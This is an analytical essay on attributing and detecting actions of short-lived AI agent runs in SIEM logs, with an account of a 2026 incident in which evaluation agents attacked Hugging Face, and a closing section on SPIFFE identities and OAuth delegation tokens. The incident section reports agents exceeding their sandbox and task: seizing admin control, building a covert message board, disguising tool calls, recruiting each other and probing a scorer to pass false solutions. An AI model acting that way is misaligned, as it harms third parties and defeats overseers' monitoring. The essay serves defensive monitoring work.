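Nobody will investigate run 61650 unless an alert or a customer complaint draws attention to its download. The baselines and correlation rules that raise such alerts usually start by grouping records by identity. This works poorly for the example fleet, because either all 6,000 runs an hour share one account or each run has its own account that lasts three minutes.

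### A baseline needs more history than a run has

SIEM vendors publish how much history their software uses. The periods below come from Exabeam, Microsoft (for its SIEM, Sentinel), Splunk's *Time-series models*, Logpoint's *UEBA* and a Google Cloud guide to writing detection rules.

| Vendor | What the software compares | History | Equivalent in three-minute runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exabeam | Most behaviour of a user or entity | About 14 days (7 to 28 for some rules) | 6,720 |
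| Microsoft | Particular types of event | Typically 7 to 21 days | 3,360 to 10,080 |
| Splunk | Data sent out by a user or device | 30 days | 14,400 |
| Logpoint | Behaviour of users and entities | At least 30 days | 14,400 or more |
| Google Cloud | Logins in an hour (a sample rule) | 30 days | 14,400 |

Products differ in how they handle an identity with no history. Exabeam's software holds back any rule that needs a mature baseline until the identity has one. If every run has its own account, those rules will never fire. Exabeam calls this gap "innate to any detection model based on historical baselining". It is describing agents that last for hours or days, which is far longer than a three-minute run.

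Other software treats novelty as a warning sign. According to Microsoft, Sentinel can mark an action as the first of its kind by that user in 180 days, and an account as new if it is under 30 days old. If each run has its own account, every account is new and the first action in every run is the first of its kind for that account. This produces at least 144,000 accurate but useless marks a day. The marks are background information and don't all become alerts. Microsoft also says that changes to user profiles reach Sentinel's table of identities within 15 minutes, by which time an account that lasts three minutes may no longer exist.

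A sample rule from Google Cloud fires when an hour's logins exceed the 30-day average plus three standard deviations. If the software treats missing history as zero, the threshold for a new account is 0 + 3 × 0 = 0, so the first login triggers an alert. Google's guide also describes a function that counts the days on which a user has performed an activity, so a rule can exclude accounts with a count of zero. But then the rule never fires for an agent run, as with Exabeam.

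A shared account such as svc-agents has plenty of history, but its baseline describes the whole fleet. Suppose the fleet makes 6,000 runs an hour, and each run independently has a one in ten chance of downloading a single customer file. The account then downloads an average of 600 files an hour, with a standard deviation of √(6,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 23, so an alert set at three standard deviations requires about 70 extra downloads. If run 61650 spent all 50 of its actions downloading customer files, the hour's count would rise to about 650, just over two standard deviations above the average. The run could therefore download 50 times as many files as any other without raising an alert. Real fleets are usually busier at some hours than at others, which widens the baseline and makes such a run even harder to detect.

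### Correlation rules merge runs or split a campaign

A correlation rule that counts events keeps a separate count for each identity. For example, a rule might fire when one account downloads more than 20 customer files in an hour. The SIEM starts counting at the account's first download and drops each download from the count after an hour. Ruth Pell, who downloads about 12 files a day, would not reach the limit on a normal day.

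The tally for svc-agents would stay at about 600. The security team would have to exempt the account or raise the limit above 600, and either change would let a run download as many files as it could.

Rules about sequences fail differently, by wrongly attributing real events from separate runs to one actor. Suppose a rule fires when a customer file is downloaded and more than one megabyte then leaves the company through the same account and gateway within an hour. When runs share the account and gateway, any large upload follows some other run's download. If 60 runs an hour legitimately send customers a large report, the rule will produce about 60 false matches an hour.

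Giving every run its own account replaces this problem with the opposite one, because 20 runs can download 20 files each, 400 in all, without any tally exceeding the limit. In principle, the fleet could download 120,000 files an hour this way. Attackers' agents already spread their work out. Elastic, another SIEM vendor, describes the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, as some 17,600 actions across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running code).

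An agent that uses several credentials also gets a separate tally for each. In an example from Exabeam, one agent appears as "API_KEY_12345" in a code repository, "svc-agent-bot" in a database and "agent.service@company.com" in outgoing email.

A SIEM can group records by something other than an account. In SC Media's *Why context rules in the AI era*, David Mytton, chief executive of the security vendor Arcjet, argues for correlating everything from one piece of work. Reading a customer record, applying a credit and sending an email may each be reasonable, he says, but the sequence carries a different risk. His approach needs a trace identifier that follows the work from system to system. It can also miss a campaign spread over several tasks, and Mytton mentions a user who triggers risky actions across multiple sessions.

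For the 400 files, the company could count downloads by the outside address the files were then sent to, and raise an alert when one address receives more than 20. That would catch the 20 runs whatever accounts they used, unless they also used different addresses. A count works only on a field that the attacker keeps constant, so the company needs several rules that count by different fields.

### About 7,200 false alerts a day

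Suppose that ten of the fleet's 7.2 million actions in a day are harmful and that the SIEM catches nine of them. Its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, meaning that it raises an alert for one harmless action in a thousand:

- False alerts: (7,200,000 − 10) × 0.001 ≈ 7,200
- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- Chance that an alert is true: 9 ÷ 7,209 ≈ 0.12%, or about one in 800

This detector is quite good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. One in 720,000 actions is harmful, and an action that triggers an alert is about 900 times as likely to be harmful as the average action. But harmful actions are so rare that analysts would still have to work through about 800 alerts to find each one. Overlooking this rarity is called the base-rate fallacy.

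According to the title of an Elastic article, the company's own security team took 30 minutes to assess an alert before automation and under three minutes afterwards. Assessing the fleet's alerts would take about 450 analysts working an eight-hour shift every day at 30 minutes per alert, and would still take about 45 at three minutes.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true | Eight-hour shifts a day, at 30 minutes an alert |
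|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7,200 | 1 in 801 | 451 |
| 0.01% | 720 | 1 in 81 | 46 |
| 0.001% | 72 | 1 in 9 | 5 |
| 0.000125% | 9 | 1 in 2 | 1 |

The 0.1% rate is an assumption, and some systems do better. At Anthropic's August rate of one blocked decision in 47,000, the example fleet would have about 150 blocks a day. That rate includes both justified and mistaken blocks. SIEM vendors acknowledge that unusual behaviour is weak evidence. Microsoft says that anomalies found by Sentinel's machine-learning rules aren't necessarily malicious or even suspicious by themselves. In March 2026, it discontinued two of these detections because their results were poor.

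Analysts also don't have to treat each alert separately. Exabeam's software combines alerts into a case when several occur within a set period and their combined risk passes a threshold. Suppose the company opens a case only when the same run sets off at least two alerts. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, a harmless run of 50 actions has a 4.9% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), but only a 0.12% chance of causing two or more. About 170 harmless runs a day would set off two or more alerts.

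If the ten harmful actions came in pairs from five runs, as with run 61650's download and upload, the SIEM would catch both actions 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so it would open cases for about four of the five runs. Analysts would have about 175 cases a day, and one in 43 would be real. The gain is smaller when false alarms share a cause, for instance when an unusual but legitimate task breaks several rules at once.

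This improvement requires a run label on every record. Without one, the SIEM would group the alerts under svc-agents in one huge case that never closes. Poor attribution therefore makes harmful runs harder to detect, as well as harder to investigate.

Anomaly detection can still work against agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that AI-assisted detection first revealed the July intrusion. Elastic explains that a language model correlated signals that separate rules might have left unconnected. This one success doesn't show how many false alarms the company was also handling. An alert is also useful only if somebody responds, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

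### Baselines for a type, a task or an owner

When a run has too little history of its own, the software can compare it with similar runs. GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, has done something like this for Kubernetes since November 2023. Its model of normal behaviour uses features such as the configuration of a pod or container, the network a request comes from and the user agent (AWS, 2023). It can therefore compare a pod that started ten seconds ago with earlier pods of the same configuration. Sentinel and Splunk's software can also compare a user with a group of peers.

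A baseline shared by all runs of the same agent type accumulates history quickly. If every run in the example fleet is the same type, the baseline would cover 144,000 runs after one day and about two million after Exabeam's usual 14 days. It would still need at least a week of data to include a weekend, but individual runs would not need baselines of their own.

A baseline for one type of agent is good at detecting actions that type never takes. If an invoice agent reads a password from the cluster and none of the previous two million runs did so, the software can raise an alert on the first attempt. The baseline works less well when the same type of agent does different kinds of work. Suppose 95% of runs answer questions and download one file each, while 5% review accounts and download 40. The average is 2.95 files and the standard deviation is 8.5, so a question-answering run that downloads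 20 files is only 2.0 standard deviations above the average. A separate baseline for each kind of task would immediately show that 20 files is far too many for a question.

| Baseline kept for | What it can detect | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Agent type | Actions that this type doesn't normally take | Actions normal for the type but wrong for the task |
| Kind of task | Too much activity for this kind of request | Misuse within a task that varies widely |
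| Owner | A sudden change in what one person's agents do | Which run caused the change; misuse of the person's own account amid the agents' activity |

The labels also have to be reliable, and an attacker can copy a user agent already in the baseline. Logpoint updates its baselines daily, so if a misleading document gradually changed the behaviour of all the runs, the new behaviour could become part of the baseline.

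Run 61650 might pass all three comparisons, because invoice agents often download customer files, the task concerned a customer, and Pell's agents do such work every day. But frequency alone can't show whether this question required a contact list.

In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Brian Golumbeck of the security firm Optiv proposes giving each agent a fixed scope and either stopping actions outside it or referring them for a decision. A scope requires no history and applies from a run's first action, but somebody has to define it narrowly enough to exclude contacts.csv. In the same article, Jon Baker of the security firm AttackIQ warns that an outside attacker's agent may behave much like an internal agent pushing against its limits.

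### Rules that look for outcomes

Elastic recommends watching for harmful outcomes, even when an approved agent causes them. It lists four:

- A program that processes data or serves web requests starts a command shell, a downloader or a decoder.
- Something collects passwords, keys or tokens from a machine.
- Somebody uses those credentials, for example to read further secrets.
- A recently created program, or one associated with an AI tool, contacts an unusual destination.

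A file-conversion program has little reason to open a command shell, so a rule that alerts when it does can work without thirty days of history or the name of the run. The rule can also have a low false-alarm rate, because few harmless actions match it. This advantage is smaller for coding agents, which may run commands all day. Elastic suggests adjusting noisy rules based on which program started which and what the machine is for, while keeping the rules for the four outcomes enabled.

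Elastic says its existing rules cover multiple stages of the Hugging Face intrusion. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and Elastic doesn't claim to cover every variant the agents tried or agents designed to evade its rules. It also replayed the intrusion through its alert-grouping software, using public reports and mock data. The replay shows how the software handles the published account, but it can't establish whether the rules would have caught the original attack in time.

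Some of the recommended rules also depend on history or identity. One fires the first time a caller asks AWS which identity it is using, and another fires when an access key appears at a new network address. A fleet of agents with new credentials and reused addresses could trigger such rules constantly. The rule that detects rapid reads of several Kubernetes secrets has to count the reads, so it may miss an attacker who spreads them across many accounts.

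The case for outcome rules rests partly on the view that the attack on Hugging Face was conventional. Cardiet (2026), in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, calls it a chain of familiar techniques "run without fatigue", and ReversingLabs quotes Dor Sarig as saying that the "tireless, parallel" operator is new. Existing detection settings may still be inadequate, even for familiar techniques. A Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem, which a co-author describes for the SANS Institute, calls for detection tuned to parallel and bursty agent activity.

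Outcome rules also don't identify which run was responsible. Elastic notes that when attackers run code inside a worker program, their commands may appear under a legitimate service account. An alert that svc-agents has read a password is useful, but any of about 300 runs could be responsible. Run 61650 opened no shell and stole no password. Of the four outcomes, only the unusual destination might have exposed it.

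### What vendors now offer for agents

Exabeam introduced detections for AI agents in the first quarter of 2026. They flag a user's first successful use of an agent tool, unusual numbers of requests, attempts to plant instructions in an agent's input (prompt injection) and breaches of an AI platform's safety rules. Exabeam claims complete coverage only for what it calls digital workers, which are lasting agents with their own accounts in an organization's directory. Its existing baselines work on these agents as they do on employees. Registering each of 144,000 daily runs in the same way would bring back the problem of missing history, because every account would be new.

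Exabeam describes its own visibility into agents that use several credentials as fragmented. It is developing software that will tag an agent's operations with the agent's identity, and is still researching how to link several credentials to one agent. In its example of a compromised code-review agent, Exabeam says the product can detect some signs today, such as a spike in requests, and should detect others later, such as an approval without any preceding code analysis. These are product descriptions, and the attack scenarios are illustrations, not measured results.

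Microsoft monitors agents through Defender XDR, its threat-detection product, and Agent 365, its system for managing an organisation's agents. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) is an outside security firm's guide to setting up this monitoring. Defender covers agents built with several Microsoft tools, other agents built with the Agent 365 developer kit, and some coding agents on employees' machines. Each managed agent also gets a directory identity, called an Entra Agent ID. For agents made in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code agent builder, Defender can inspect each tool call before the agent makes it and block suspicious ones.

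Blocking a call before it runs avoids much of the difficulty with short-lived agents, because the check happens while the agent is still running. But the default rules only record what they find, and Scalzi recommends adding one that blocks. Protection for local coding agents is still in preview on Microsoft's beta channel and officially supports four products. Some features may also require an Agent 365 add-on or a more expensive licence. An organisation that wrote its own orchestrator would probably have to adopt the developer kit before Defender could monitor its agents in the same way.

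Scalzi explains how to configure the product and doesn't test its accuracy. A buyer judging either vendor's product would want an independent trial on a mixed fleet that measures the number of harmful runs caught, the number of false alerts per million actions, and the share of alerts linked to the correct run.

### Which faults lie in the SIEM and which in its data

If every record in the example fleet carried a correct run number, agent type, task and owner, the SIEM could count activity by run and would mostly stop merging runs under svc-agents. It could also detect a campaign split among many runs, provided the runs shared a task, owner or destination and somebody had written a rule for it. Both failures therefore come mainly from missing labels in the data, and a company that sends unlabelled records to a better SIEM will still have them.

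Even with the labels, a three-minute run wouldn't have thirty days of history for a baseline. Building a baseline for each identity is a design choice that suits such runs poorly, though baselines for agent types and tasks can replace part of it. Some products are also built on the assumption that every event belongs to a user or device. Splunk's cloud service drops any event without a valid user or device, according to *Components and cautions for UEBA Content App*. A record that names only a run would have to be mapped to one of these to be included in the behaviour analysis.

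A more basic cause of the many alerts is that harmful actions are rare. If only ten in 7.2 million are harmful, any detector that even occasionally flags harmless actions will produce mostly false alerts. Run labels let analysts combine evidence, which reduced about 7,200 alerts to 175 cases. But analysts still can't tell from the labels whether Pell's customer needed the contact list, because ordinary audit records leave out the run's task and what it had read.

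## How agent actions were traced in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had meant to keep them off the internet. Both companies had extensive records. Hugging Face could list thousands of the attacker's actions without knowing whose agents had taken them. OpenAI had transcripts of its agents' work but didn't know that the agents had attacked anyone. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same event.

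### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days after the attacker's last known action. It didn't name an operator, but said that the attacker's software seemed to use a security research framework and that the model might be either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available one without restrictions. Neither guess about the model was right. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it had built for internal use, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had run with reduced safeguards.

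Investigators usually start by looking up the credential's owner, which would have led them to the wrong people. According to OpenAI, the agents used other people's Hugging Face credentials, which they had found exposed on the internet. The user recorded for a request made with one of these credentials is a real person who had nothing to do with it, just as Ruth Pell is the user recorded for run 61650, which used her token. The network address was little more useful, because the agents worked largely through an application that a customer of the cloud computing provider Modal was running without a login. A program on Hugging Face's own servers also collected and carried out instructions that the agents had left in a public dataset. Those actions would presumably appear in the logs under the server's own account.

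ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of the case, says that each new sandbox on the outside application started with a fresh identity and a random hostname. An investigator could use hostnames to tell sandboxes apart, but not necessarily agent runs, because one run might use many sandboxes and several runs might send commands through the same application.

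On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary. The company had recovered about 17,600 actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, an average of 2.8 actions each. Investigators made these clusters afterwards, and nothing in the summary suggests that each one corresponds to an agent run.

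Much of this detail came from some of the attacking agents' own logs, which Hugging Face retrieved from the outside application while shutting the intrusion down. It matched the commands in them with records from its servers, its API and the affected pod. Hugging Face was fortunate to get these logs, because a provider can easily discard a sandbox and everything in it. An attacker could also have falsified them, but comparing them with Hugging Face's own records protects against this for actions that appear in both. The 17,600 actions are those the company could recover, and the agents may have taken more.

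noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the count for each day. The five figures add up to 17,613, the total in an animated replay of the attack, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. Two-thirds of the actions fell on Saturday 11 July and Sunday 12 July. Over the whole period the agents averaged about 163 actions an hour. That is a lot to read by hand, but the example fleet would produce 17,613 records in three and a half minutes. If the fleet's records and the attacker's were in the same log, about one in 1,800 would belong to the attack.

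According to the SANS Institute article on the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, responders also had to sort through the agents' monologues and benchmark code that resembled malware. Someone who knew the agents were taking a hacking test might have recognised the code quickly, but Hugging Face didn't know that at first. Not knowing who operated the agents therefore made their actions harder to interpret.

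Some of Hugging Face's conclusions are about things it didn't find. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that reviewed logs showing no bulk extraction of data don't prove that no data left Hugging Face's systems.

### Alerts that didn't reach the staff on call

Hugging Face's security systems detected the intrusion while it was happening. According to ZenML, several layers produced signals, including the SIEM and the monitoring of running programs, and an AI-based security agent combined them and identified an attack. The system then rated the attack as less serious than it was and didn't alert the staff on call. ZenML says this delayed the response but doesn't say by how long. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* describes the same sequence.

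noze reads the timeline differently and says that correlation was what had been missing, so the signals never formed a single picture during the attack. ZenML's version is probably closer to the truth, because it fits Hugging Face's own announcement, which credited correlation with the discovery and reported faster paging of responders.

The two explanations call for different repairs. A SIEM that can't connect its signals needs better labels or better rules. If the SIEM connected them but rated the result too low, more labels might not have helped, and the company needed to change its severity ratings and how it pages staff at weekends. Both problems may have occurred, at different stages. The SANS Institute article says that the early reconnaissance consisted of weak signals that individually fell below the escalation threshold.

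### Two warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI ran each test in its own container. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally, and many research workloads shared one Artifactory credential by design. OpenAI's report lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks that the environment's controls were supposed to address.

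Agents began leaving files in the package service in April. In May some of them found files that others had left, and started using the service as a message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's report doesn't say what the team did with this information.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the service and created accounts with names such as "minizfe78". An audit record with this name identifies the exact account, but no employee requested the account and no directory entry links it to a person. During the July cleanup, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

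On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Despite the shared credential, responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and broadly understood what was happening, including that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

The agents' heavy use of the service made it unavailable late on 4 July, and an alert the next day led to a second investigation. This time responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that somebody had administrator control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had also removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaw the agents had used. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about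 the message board or how significant the communication between agents was. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the following day agents had built another board.

OpenAI's leaders lacked information that the company already had. Others there had known about the message board since late May, and the responders of 27 June had described it correctly. Better audit records would not obviously have helped.

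Removing a shared credential also doesn't give each run its own identity. On 9 July, according to OpenAI's list of events, the rebuilt package service issued anonymous access tokens valid for a year. A record of a request made with such a token would not identify the requester.

### How the two investigations met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the announcement, as a customer checking whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI did not yet have evidence that its agents were involved.

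At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual calls to identity services by roles associated with Artifactory. Responders connected these calls to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. A separate attack, on OpenAI's own infrastructure, had triggered the alert, and nothing about it suggested a link to Hugging Face at the time.

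The investigation led to an account on an outside storage platform that OpenAI doesn't name. Agents had used the account to store files and stolen credentials. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion, and that its own investigation had found the hostname of OpenAI's package service and the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail of the incident is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled.

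The credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, since two attackers can steal the same secret. OpenAI's report says only that the match made a common incident possible. The hostname and the storage account are stronger evidence, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use either. All three together make a coincidence very unlikely, but they identified the organisation and the evaluation, not the individual runs.

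No trace identifier connected the companies' logs, so the link depended on each company keeping a list of what it had found. Such a list can easily be incomplete. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded the rest. If Hugging Face had missed the two matching credentials, its reply on 20 July might have revealed less.

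Hugging Face may already have had the hostname when it wrote that it didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the hostname or whether it showed who owned the machine. An internal machine's hostname often means something only to the company that runs it, and Hugging Face had no directory to look it up in.

The published timelines still differ after the match. In noze's summary of Hugging Face's account, the attacker had full control of the sandbox on the outside application from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's first confirmed entry for this is at 11:34, seven and a half hours later. The word "confirmed" suggests that OpenAI may lack evidence of the earlier commands, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean a clock was wrong.

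### How outside researchers counted the agents

Hugging Face's summary of 27 July refers to the attacker as "the agent", as if there had been only one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are from METR, which studies the capabilities and risks of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let the three outside researchers work on its premises for six days.

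Investigators had two main sets of records. One was a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and written reasoning of a single agent run. If one agent posted a stolen credential on the board, any of the 1,200 agents could have used it, but investigators can use the transcripts to find the run that did. OpenAI's report, for example, describes one GPT-5.6 agent that took a credential from the board and read ten protected rows of a dataset.

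Counting agents from the messages alone would have been unreliable, because agents chose their own names. The agent that founded the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later another agent with the same task arrived and took a name that also began with PHASEONE. The researchers at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

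Finding the right transcripts was also difficult. Each run had a transcript, but OpenAI had to work out which ones belonged to the incident, and the experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. OpenAI originally planned a single visit by the researchers, from 29 to 31 July. They returned on 5 and 6 August to ask how OpenAI had put the data together, and again on 15 and 16 August, when OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts because their second report had noted gaps. By then, almost four weeks had passed since OpenAI stopped the evaluation.

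The count has several other weaknesses:

- Agents also communicated in other places, and the data omits a small fraction of their messages and activity.
- The researchers reconstructed the times of messages and transcript entries, so these may be slightly wrong.
- The transcripts were so long that the researchers delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.
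- About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some tool calls that agents had successfully disguised.
- Many runs in two separate batches ended at the same point early on 12 July, and the researchers don't know why.

Finally, even the reason an agent run ended was unclear. An orchestrator that recorded why each run stopped would probably have settled this.

The researchers hadn't seen OpenAI's own report, so they didn't check it, and they didn't examine how the company had handled its investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they state that it withheld nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark. They accepted no payment but used free API credits worth roughly $400,000. This gives little reason to doubt the approximate size of the two numbers. But the count of 700 is approximate, and some of the 700 may have contributed only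 messages, files or advice without touching Hugging Face's systems.

### Who gave the instructions, and why the agents followed them

OpenAI launched each agent with a challenge and meant them to work separately, but they started giving each other work on the board. The second PHASEONE agent sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those sent while it was active. Agents that accepted these assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had received work directly or indirectly from the second PHASEONE agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be from about 17% to 48%.

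A log of OpenAI's own launches would show that OpenAI had started both agents but not that one had recruited the other. The agents had also divided single operations among runs. On 12 July, some runs read secrets from Hugging Face's systems and left them in a public place, and other runs later downloaded and decrypted them. A record of the download doesn't show which run took the secrets, and that run may have ended before they were used.

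The transcripts also led to a different explanation of the attack. Hugging Face inferred on 27 July that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, and OpenAI's report gives largely the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who had read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents treated their challenge as impossible, so they looked for a way to make a false solution pass. The five stolen datasets, which Hugging Face connects with the benchmark, fit either explanation. A model's written reasoning doesn't prove what caused its behaviour, but here the messages on the board support it.

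OpenAI also found that 198 of the 898 challenges, or 22%, had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the challenges that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved challenge was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI established only afterwards that most of the strange activity came from a small group of challenges. An investigator could have noticed this earlier if each record in the package service's log had included the run's challenge.

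As the attack grew, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined it. According to Wijk and colleagues, they recognised that it was outside their task but wanted to help the other agents. Knowing which agent ran a particular command therefore explains less about what went wrong than it would if a single agent had misbehaved. Investigators still need to identify the agent's run to establish which credentials it had and what it did with them.

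### Where the time went

OpenAI's report covers several separate discoveries, which took very different amounts of time:

| What the agents did | When OpenAI discovered it | When OpenAI told the affected company |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged messages through the package service, from 12 May | Around 26 May | Internal |
| Took administrator control of the package service, 26 June | Alert on 27 June; compromise recognised on 5 July | 6 July, to JFrog, which makes the software |
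| Used a customer's account on a storage platform, 9 to 13 July | By 20 July | No date given |
| Entered Hugging Face's production systems, 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's own announcement |
| Took control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure, 19 July | Alert the same day | Internal |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on the day it was found, so the nine-day delay was entirely the time OpenAI took to find it. The eight days between the alert on 27 June and the recognition of the compromise on 5 July were mainly due to the judgement of responders, who had found the source of the activity and let it continue. The restart on 7 July resulted from poor communication, since the people who understood the message board were apparently not the people in charge of the response.

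Hugging Face's delay in alerting its staff was also a fault of its process or of the software's severity rating, because the signals were in its systems. However, it could not have reliably identified OpenAI as the operator, even by examining its logs more carefully. The logs contained borrowed identities, an outside company's machines and perhaps an unfamiliar hostname, but only OpenAI had the information that it was running a test.

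OpenAI, on the other hand, probably had enough evidence to make the connection when it read Hugging Face's announcement, on 16 or 17 July, of an attack by a swarm of AI agents. At the height of the attack, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned Hugging Face. Nobody had searched the board for the company's name, though doing so might have saved three days.

Missing labels probably slowed the response on 19 July. The alert identified roles belonging to the package service, and responders had to work out that an ExploitGym evaluation was responsible for the activity. They began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert, and might have started sooner if the roles' records had included the evaluation's name. OpenAI doesn't say how that time was spent, so some of it may have gone to deciding what to do. The company is now building tools that can stop evaluations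 by workload, agent type or task, and these will need labels of this kind.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight. If it is correct, the agents' reasoning already contained warning signs, but no person or system checked it in time. Under OpenAI's new procedure for the most serious of these alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied on 27 June, the responders would have had to stop the evaluation, because they already knew the activity was real.

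## Giving each agent run an identity and recording who delegated to it

For run 61650 to appear by name in the log, Ruth Pell's company has to give the run its own credential and make other systems record it. The company also needs evidence that the run was working for Pell. A workload identity system can provide the credential. It issues an identity to a running program after checking what the program is and where it runs. For the evidence, the company can use delegation tokens, which carry the names of the people and programs that passed on their authority.

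### How SPIRE identifies a running program

SPIFFE is an open standard for naming software, and SPIRE is a widely used program that implements it. A SPIFFE name looks like a web address, for example spiffe://example.com/agents/invoice. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central server that signs identities and a helper program on each machine. On Amazon's cloud, the invoice agent would get its name like this:

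1. An administrator registers the name on the server, together with properties that a program must have to receive it, such as a particular Kubernetes service account.
2. The helper proves which machine it is on by sending the server an identity document that AWS issued to that machine. The server checks the document with AWS.
3. The server sends the helper the registrations that apply to its machine and signs a certificate for each.
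4. The invoice agent starts and asks the helper for its identity. It doesn't present a password.
5. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is asking, looks up that process's properties, and hands over the certificate whose registration matches them.

The properties come from the machine and from Kubernetes, so a program can't get another program's name by asking for it. That makes the name more trustworthy than a CloudTrail session name, which the caller chooses. But the checks cover only the process and its surroundings. They can establish that the caller is the invoice agent's container, but not what task it has received or which documents it has read.

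A program can receive its identity as an X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use, or as a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short piece of signed text. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists default lifetimes of one hour for a certificate and five minutes for a JWT. A service that receives either one can log the SPIFFE name, the issuer and the expiry time. If the token has a unique identifier, the service may also be able to log which token the caller used. HashiCorp describes this identifier as helpful for audit trails, but its Vault software, which can also issue SPIFFE tokens, includes it only if the operator turns on a setting.

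The registration above covers every run of the invoice agent, so its name in a log could refer to any of about 300 runs. To name a single run, the orchestrator has to register spiffe://example.com/agents/run-61650 and tie it to a property that only this run has, such as a label on its pod. SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE* explains that the server refreshes its copy of the list of registrations every five seconds by default, and each helper checks for changes every five seconds. A run could therefore wait about ten seconds for its name, or 6% of its lifetime. An orchestrator that numbers its runs in order can avoid the wait by registering the next few hundred names in advance.

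### Impersonation and delegation

SPIRE can establish that a request came from run 61650, but not that the run was working for Pell. For that, the company can use OAuth, the standard that lets you give an app permission to read your calendar. In *RFC 8693*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in January 2020, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define an OAuth extension called token exchange. A program sends a token to an authorisation server and gets back a new one suited to the next service it will call.

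The request must include a subject token, which identifies the person for whom the program is making the request. It may also include an actor token, which identifies the program that will do the work. If the program sends only the subject token, the server can only issue an impersonation token, which identifies Pell but doesn't show the document store that a program is involved. If the program sends both, the server can issue a delegation token that names Pell and the program separately, depending on its policy.

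A developer who leaves out the actor token will probably not notice, because the download still works and the log entry shows "rpell". Nobody will see that the actor's name is missing until somebody investigates.

Suppose that run 61650 has handed the download to its first sub-agent, run-61650-a. Three exchanges lead to the document store:

1. The orchestrator exchanges Pell's token, using its own SPIFFE token as the actor token. The result names Pell as the subject and the orchestrator as the actor.
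2. Run 61650 exchanges that token, using its own identity as the actor. The server makes the run the current actor and moves the orchestrator one level down.
3. The sub-agent does the same, and receives this token:

```
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.example.com",
  "aud": "https://docs.example.com",
  "iat": 1791382660,
  "exp": 1791382720,
  "jti": "e41c7a",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "sub": "rpell",
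  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agents/run-61650-a",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agents/run-61650",
      "act": {
        "sub": "spiffe://example.com/orchestrator"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

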